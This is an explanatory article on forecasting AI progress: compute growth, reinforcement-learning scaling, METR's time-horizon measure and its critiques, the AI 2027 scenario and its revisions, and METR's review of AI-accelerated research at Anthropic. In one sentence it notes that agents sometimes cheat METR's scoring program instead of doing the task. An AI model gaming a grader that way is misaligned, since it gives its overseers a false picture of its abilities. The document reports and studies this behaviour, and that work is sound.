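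Two or three OOMs above GPT-4 would be 2 × 10^27 to 2 × 10^28 FLOP, or 4 to 40 times Grok 4. The hardware for the lower figure exists. A data centre with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, running at 40% of its peak speed, could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. It is less clear whether a developer will devote that much compute to one run. The growth rate of 0.7 OOMs a year is an average since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*. Epoch AI observed in its newsletter in 2026 that abilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

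Spending is still rising fast enough to support the trend. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Since a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year, Anthropic's compute should be growing roughly sixfold a year and OpenAI's 4.5-fold, though much of it serves customers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's plans that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

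The trend will be harder to sustain after 2027. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Without that third, training compute would grow by about 0.5 OOMs a year instead of 0.7, and any compute-based forecast of longer agent tasks would slow too. The computing power of all AI chips sold is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so a developer whose compute grows fivefold a year doubles its share of the world's supply annually. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of that supply at the end of 2025. If its share doubled every year, OpenAI would need the entire supply in about three years. This fits Aschenbrenner's expectation that growth would slow sharply in the early 2030s.

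### How far RL can scale

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, three months after the essay. The model had learned through RL to think at length before answering, much as Aschenbrenner had suggested. Progress has continued despite the data wall. Since its release, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning.

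There is much less evidence about how performance depends on RL compute. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Redwood Research found that o3 did about one standard deviation better on competitive programming and a difficult maths exam. The step from o1-preview to o1 was similar. Two steps are too few to establish a scaling law, and both tests suit RL because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI says there isn't enough public data to establish a trend in post-training compute.

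Early gains from RL may also have taken unusually little compute. In an invented example, pretraining uses 100 units of compute and RL uses 1. Making RL ten times larger raises the total from 101 to 110. A second tenfold increase raises it to 200, and a third to 1,100. Once RL takes up a large part of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget itself. Developers can still improve the tasks and methods, and Epoch AI's index had not slowed by November 2026.

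By then, developers had made progress on all three of the changes Aschenbrenner wanted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. If software had improved tenfold a year since GPT-4, which is Epoch AI's best guess, effective compute would also have grown by more than his five OOMs. At his own rate, it would have grown by about 3.5 OOMs.

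The drop-in remote worker had not clearly arrived by November 2026, when Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it sets for employees. Aschenbrenner's forecast has 13 months left. But if the higher estimate of software progress is right, five OOMs were not enough to produce the worker he described, and his mistake was in how he translated OOMs into jobs.

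## METR's time horizon: measuring the trend in agents directly

METR gives agents tasks, finds out how long the same tasks take people, and reports the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. This measures agents directly, whereas Aschenbrenner converted compute into jobs. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which uses the trend in time horizons to forecast when coding will be automated, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs."

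### How METR measures a horizon

Thomas Kwa, Ben West and their colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person seconds. One of the harder ones, speeding up a Python program by moving its calculations to a graphics chip, takes a specialist about eight hours (*Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*).

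METR hired people with an average of about five years' experience in the relevant field, gave them the same instructions as the agents and asked them to work as fast as they could. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took on successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Each agent attempts each task several times, usually six in METR's current procedure. A program scores the results, and METR's staff check for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program instead of doing the work.

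For each agent, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. α measures how capable the agent is, and β how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so:

50% time horizon = 2^(α/β) minutes

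A hypothetical agent with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2^7 = 128 minutes, or a little over two hours. The curve gives it an 87% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 24% chance on an eight-hour one. Its 80% horizon is 26 minutes, about a fifth of its 50% horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts new results, explains that the hours in a time horizon measure a task's difficulty for people, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean, as people often assume, that the agent can work by itself for two hours. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't have an even chance on every task that long. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded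 on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR counts a task as long only if it is hard to split up. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

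### From seven months to four

The original study covered 13 leading models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. Six years at that rate is just over ten doublings, which multiplies the horizon by more than a thousand.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected others, for a total of 228. The number of tasks lasting at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the recent trend became steeper:

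| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The revised figure for 2019 onwards reuses the old estimates for models before GPT-4.)

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, fitted METR's data themselves and got a doubling time of 129 days since 2023. Because they used the same data, their result confirms METR's arithmetic but not its measurements. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* is better support, because it also found a speed-up in other measures of capability, starting around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

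Written reasoning seems to matter a great deal to this trend. In tests where models must answer without first reasoning in writing, horizons have doubled only about once a year. Over three years, that pace gives an eightfold increase, compared with a 512-fold increase if horizons double every four months.

These are some of the estimates behind the trend:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
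|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first five rows show the January figures. METR corrected a modelling mistake in March, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the later figure for Opus 4.5 as 4.9 hours.

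The intervals widen near the bottom of the table because the suite had few tasks that were hard for those models. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are as long as Mythos Preview's estimated horizon, and when METR added that model in May 2026, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When an agent succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the curve is fitted to very few failures, so a single task can move the estimate by hours.

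METR released a suite of more open-ended and much longer tasks on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) announced it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months.

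### From 12 hours to a working month

Forecasters like the measure because extending it takes one line of arithmetic. A working month is about 167 hours, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. The number of doublings needed is:

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8

At seven months each, that takes about 27 months and ends in May 2028. At four months each, it takes 15 months and ends in May 2027. But the starting point is uncertain too:

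| Opus 4.6's true horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | At seven months each | At four months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | 35 months | 20 months |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 27 months | 15 months |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 9 months | 5 months |

At the slower rate, the uncertainty about one model's horizon moves the date by more than two years, which is over twice the effect of choosing between the two rates.

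All these dates are for 50% success. An employer might want 80%, which for an agent like the hypothetical one above would take another 2.3 doublings, or 9 to 16 months. METR says the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. It doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort them. Some readers of *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January revision, thought the 50% and 80% trends had begun to separate. One wrote that on the 80% chart, Opus 4.6 lay more or less on a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2, without the leap that had excited people on the 50% chart. If so, part of that leap may have been noise.

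The post gave a different reason to expect slower growth. It calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and attributed the increase to the rapid early expansion of RL. It predicted that the old rate would return in 2026 or 2027, once that expansion reached the limits of the compute budget. The 3.6-month doubling reported in November suggests that growth hadn't slowed yet, though the tasks used to measure it had changed.

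### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, forecast the longest measured time horizon at the end of the year. Opus 4.5 then had the longest, at about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, in case the faster recent trend was real. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th percentile was 40.

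On 5 March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this forecast already looked much too low. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and more than doubled its horizon. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, but she also looked at the results on individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. She could no longer believe that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

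If a working week means about 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is well above Cotra's January median and well short of her March guess. The new suite isn't the one she was forecasting, and the year has a few weeks left. Still, in January she put only a 20% chance on a result above 40 hours, even after adjusting for faster progress.

Cotra also doubted that the measure would mean much beyond a few weeks. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failed test, but a month-long project is easier to divide, and people nearly always split a project of several years into smaller pieces. She suggested that many large software projects may be "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". An agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then work on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others carrying out the pieces. She thought this probably wouldn't work completely,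 because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months. To the extent that it does work, the horizon measured in hours of solo work would rise sharply without the agents becoming much better at any single piece.

### What slower growth in compute would do

The horizon trend is a line fitted to past results and doesn't explain why agents improve. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) proposes growth in compute as a possible cause. Compute and horizons had both grown exponentially since 2019, but developers may not be able to sustain that growth in compute through 2030.

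Their model has two parts. First, the horizon depends on effective compute, C × A, where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Second, efficiency improves when developers run experiments, which use compute E:

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−b) × E^λ

Here λ is the benefit from more experiments, and b reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises. Dividing both sides by A gives A's percentage growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ / A^b. If experiments grow faster than ideas get harder to find, this ratio rises and A speeds up. If they grow more slowly, A slows down. It settles where:

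growth of A = (λ/b) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a developer's research compute, so that C and E grow at the same rate. Let e be the percentage rise in the horizon when training compute rises by 1%. Adding the direct effect of training compute to its effect through algorithms gives:

growth of horizon = e × (1 + λ/b) × growth of compute

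Since horizon and compute have both grown at steady rates, they infer that e has been constant. Horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth.

They estimate that e is about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/b at OpenAI, so the multiplier is 0.45 × 1.95 ≈ 0.88. If compute grows fourfold a year, which is two doublings, the horizon doubles about 1.8 times a year, or every seven months, which matches the historical trend. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon takes nearly 14 months to double.

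The researchers estimated the effect of a slowdown in compute growth using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is shorter to begin with, so more of its growth to one month falls in the slow years.

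As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training methods stay the same and the compute varies. Over about four orders of magnitude, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, as the theory requires, but flattened a little at the top. When they allowed for this flattening, the delay in reaching even a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. The evidence is thin because it comes from only two families, and the researchers inferred the horizon of most of the models from other benchmarks.

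The most questionable assumption is that algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. But the model assumes AI systems won't do so much of the research that software improves quickly without more chips. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI was speeding up the company's research, which makes that assumption harder to accept.

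Time horizons have also grown faster than the trend the researchers used as the baseline for their delays. METR's original estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was about 2.3 hours. Reaching a working week of 40 hours takes 4.1 doublings, which at seven months each would have taken until early 2028. Models reached 40 hours more than a year earlier, if the new task suite is comparable with the old one. Compute may still limit progress, but agents evidently gained more from each unit of compute than they had before 2024.

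### Horizons from general test scores

METR can't test every model, so some forecasters estimate horizons from other benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It places each model's capability, C, and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, so that a model scores 50% on a benchmark when the two are equal. This allows comparisons between models that have no benchmarks in common.

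They then fitted a line linking capability to the logarithm of METR's horizons:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-4's capability score of 1.60 gives a time horizon of 3.8 minutes, compared with METR's revised estimate of 3.5 minutes. GPT-5's score of 2.65 gives 3 hours, which is between METR's original estimate of 2.3 hours and its revised estimate of 3.6 hours. The fit explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Single benchmarks usually explained less, with a median of 62%.

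The best models' capability had risen by about 0.55 a year, which under the formula means that the horizon doubles roughly every four months. Extended to October 2028, the trend reaches a capability of about 4.4. Ho and colleagues translate this as a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30. They seem to mean calendar weeks of 168 hours, because the formula gives about 1,900 hours for a score of 4.4, which is 48 working weeks of 40 hours. Reading the 17 weeks as working time would therefore understate the forecast several times over.

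The exponential formula also magnifies small errors. An error of 0.1 in a model's estimated capability makes its estimated horizon wrong by about 45%. Nobody has checked the formula on tasks lasting hundreds of hours.

### Too few human timings

In the January suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The other 26 have estimated times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human timing for 29% of tasks across the whole suite, often because too few people succeeded at them.

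*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much it matters that METR treats each task's length as exactly known. It adds the uncertainty from small samples, failed attempts and guesses. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

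Errors in METR's estimates of task length affect the trend less because the scale is logarithmic. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every agent's horizon doubles and the line moves up without changing its slope. But an error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, it would underestimate how long those tasks take an ordinary professional, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

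METR thinks its task times probably overstate how long everyday work takes, because the people it hires start each task without background knowledge. It suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new employee or a freelancer, rather than for someone who already knows the project.

### Which tasks, and how hard

The January revision showed how much time-horizon estimates depend on the choice of tasks. Changing the suite lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR acknowledged that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and that it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

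*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, pointed out that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that then separated the best models. Most were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning jobs, which developers deliberately train on. Solving one or two more of the 14 would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. The post argued that METR's chart measures what developers are already concentrating on, so progress elsewhere may be slower. It didn't accuse anyone of training for the chart.

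Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They fitted a more flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted results better than METR's did on tasks left out of the fitting.

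This mostly affects models of the GPT-4 era, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to hours, and the rescaled results matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. But they warn forecasters that data on the suite's tasks can't show how the curve behaves for longer ones. It could flatten again at a hundred hours, so that agents get through a few doublings quickly, or it could become much steeper.

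### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that can recognise success, which most jobs lack. METR agrees that its tasks are much "cleaner" than paid work, and reports that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons themselves were very different in length, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The measure barely works in some fields, such as answering questions about videos, where the time a person needs is a poor predictor of whether an AI will succeed.

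Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with figures from inside two AI companies. He extended METR's data with general capability scores and put the best models' 80% horizon on 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours. His central estimate for research tasks at OpenAI was about 12 minutes, and his estimate for Google was about 9 minutes, which makes the METR-based figure 133 and 177 times longer. When he compared the same models in both sets of data, the gaps fell to 33-fold and 41-fold.

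A gap this large is hard to dismiss, but 80% success is a demanding standard for real assignments. If a fifth of the tasks that staff give an agent are impossible or badly described, even a perfect agent can't get above 80%, however short the tasks are. METR removes such tasks from its suite when it finds them. Naam answers this objection and others in his post, including the possibility that Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data, is far ahead. His comparison also depends on the conversion from capability scores, which adds error. It is still good evidence that employers shouldn't expect an agent with a 27-hour horizon on METR's kind of task to finish a 27-hour project.

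METR's November suite addresses part of this problem by including tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of rapid-takeover forecasts, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

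## AI 2027 and its revisions

METR's trend measures the length of tasks that agents can finish. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described what might happen once agents could do most of the coding at an AI company and began to speed up AI research. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had done in 2021, but they also built forecasting models. They have since revised those models, moving their forecasts both earlier and later.

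### From stumbling agents to superintelligence

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company a few months ahead of its rivals. In mid-2025, companies sell agents as personal assistants for tasks such as ordering a burrito, but the agents are unreliable and few people use them. Coding agents improve faster, partly because a computer can check their work. OpenBrain therefore focuses on agents that help with AI research and uses each one to build the next.

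| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best system | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a fast but scatterbrained coder | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the top human research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 times |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, with Agent-4 on the way | 25 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better at AI research than any person | about 50 times |

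In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 by March 2027, a workforce equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. This speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because experiments still need chips and Agent-3 is weaker at research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning the right things from them.

Overall progress speeds up even less, because the scenario attributes only about half of past progress to better algorithms and the rest to more compute. If the compute half grows at its old rate, the total is:

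0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 times the old pace

The scenario rounds this to double. Agent-4 then adds superhuman research taste. With 300,000 copies running at about 50 times human thinking speed, OpenBrain makes a year's algorithmic progress every week. By the end of 2027, it has superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

### The most likely year and the median

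The authors chose 2027 because it was their modal year, the most likely one. Their medians, the years by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were later. A median can fall after the mode when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. In an invented example, a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%.

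Kokotajlo's median for the start of runaway progress moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Astral Codex Ten reports that the other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". FutureSearch (2025), which helped produce the timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. Enough readers took the title as a prediction that Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the website in November 2025 explaining the difference between the scenario and a prediction.

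### A curve that accelerates by assumption

The original timelines model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. This AI would be as productive as a company with 30 times its usual number of engineers, each as good as its best engineer but 30 times as fast. The simpler version combined METR's time horizons with a guess at the horizon such a coder would need, and calculated when agents would reach it.

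That date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. On an exponential curve, every doubling of the horizon takes the same time. On the accelerating curve that the authors preferred, each takes less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time:

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

If T is five months, the horizon becomes infinite in 50 months, whether agents today can handle one-minute tasks or one-day tasks. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the assumed curve, when it should depend more on evidence about agents. The pseudonymous blogger titotal made this objection in a long critique of the model in June 2025.

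The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replies that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the curve must eventually shoot upwards. It admits that this argument is confusing and depends on how one interprets horizons, and it lets users choose an ordinary exponential instead.

The reply gives a reason to expect acceleration at some point, but no way to tell when it begins. With median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the accelerating curve and in September 2028 on the exponential one. In the new model, switching from the accelerating curve to the exponential one delayed Kokotajlo's date for full coding automation by five years, to 2034. The faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, brought the exponential date back to 2030.

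### December 2025: three to five years later

The new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031. Compared with the old model's accelerating version, this was a delay of about five years:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | about 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
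| Experiments need compute as well as labour | about 1 year |

The two-year item came largely from mistakes in the old model. In that model, a permanent doubling of research output by AI would permanently double the rate of software improvement. In practice, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so a single doubling of effort speeds up progress only temporarily. The old model also overestimated the contribution of AI systems that were only partway to a superhuman coder, and a bug caused about half of the overestimate. The authors said that correcting these mistakes changed their views more than any new evidence had.

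The forecasters also became less sure that, once AI research was automated, each doubling of the research speed-up would come faster than the last. In the old model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model, with median settings and counting only improvements in research taste, each takes 1.2 times as long. As an illustration, if the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take 19 months in the old model and 13 years in the new one. More compute and better coding would shorten the 13 years. In 38% of the new model's simulations, the doublings still got faster.

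Kokotajlo accepted the later dates reluctantly. He felt full coding automation was less than five years away, but thought this intuition was probably wrong. He also expected progress to slow within a year or two, because developers could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. He listed developments that would shorten his timelines, including horizons that kept growing at their current pace and AI revenue that quadrupled in 2026.

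### Grading the scenario

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared 2025 with the scenario and arrived at its figure of 65% of the predicted pace. The single number hides large differences:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, rose from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, when the scenario had 85%.
- OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
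- Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected prediction, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the one the authors had published, which contained a graphing error.

The result also depends on the averaging method. The project averaged within categories first, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%.

The project converted this pace into dates by stretching the rest of the scenario's timeline. The scenario's rapid progress begins in January 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At 65% speed, those 21 months become 21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, which moves the start of rapid progress to December 2027 and superintelligence to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moves the start to mid-2028 and superintelligence to mid-2030.

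The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the most relevant quantity, how much AI was speeding up AI research, was only 17% of its predicted value. Much of the 65% reflected benchmark scores and the construction of data centres. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is good evidence that customers find agents useful, but it doesn't show that agents are improving their successors, which the rest of the scenario depends on.

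By August, the estimated pace was 70% to 90%, with 75% as the working figure. The new estimate left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the disappointing coding score, so the rise from 65% to 75% doesn't by itself show that progress had sped up.

### April and August 2026: shorter again

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast when an Automated Coder (AC) would arrive. This milestone is slightly weaker than the superhuman coder and is reached when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

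Much of the change came from new data. METR had revised its task suite and recent models had continued the faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he also decided that an AC would need a one-year horizon at 80% success instead of a three-year one. That removes log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings from the forecast, or about six months at his new rate. Roughly a third of his revision therefore came from his judgement about what the milestone requires.

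This weakness led the authors to look for other measures. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does. They added revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so their simplest model assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

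months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo put today's uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift at AC at 20. This gives 5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months, or May 2028. The answer is sensitive to today's uplift, which is hard to measure:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Arrival of AC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | upper figure from a METR study | spring 2029 |
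| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | autumn 2027 |

The METR study's figure is probably too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The staff survey's figure is probably too high. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May and called the results weak evidence, citing the sample size, the wording and people's poor record at judging how much AI speeds them up.

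In the fuller model, AI can also shorten the doubling time, and the authors adjusted the model's output by judgement. Their AC medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which the authors found encouraging. But the same people had chosen the settings for all three methods, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

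### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The next revision came less than three months later, mainly because of a measurement from outside the project. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about 15 interviews, reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, and took no payment from the company.

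METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, on which progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

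Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, which METR said could be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, exaggerating the recent rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The pace could have increased for reasons other than AI. For example, the company might have trained a larger class of model, which would produce a one-time jump. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

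Outsiders can't check that guess. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but it said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looks only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in pace. Scores from unreleased models make that interpretation of the basic trend much harder to defend.

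In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company's private estimate was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

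### From a doubled pace to 2027

Doubling overall progress requires a much larger speed-up for researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

1. Overall progress combines algorithms and training compute. If only algorithms speed up, they must improve about two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Better algorithms need both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress goes with the square root of labour, so labour must rise by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
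3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep the pace up, the labour speed-up has to go on growing, and by now it may need to be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold. The match is some support, but it relies on the kind of self-report that METR distrusts. Cotra stresses that a tenfold speed-up is like giving each existing researcher ten days for every calendar day, not like having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way.

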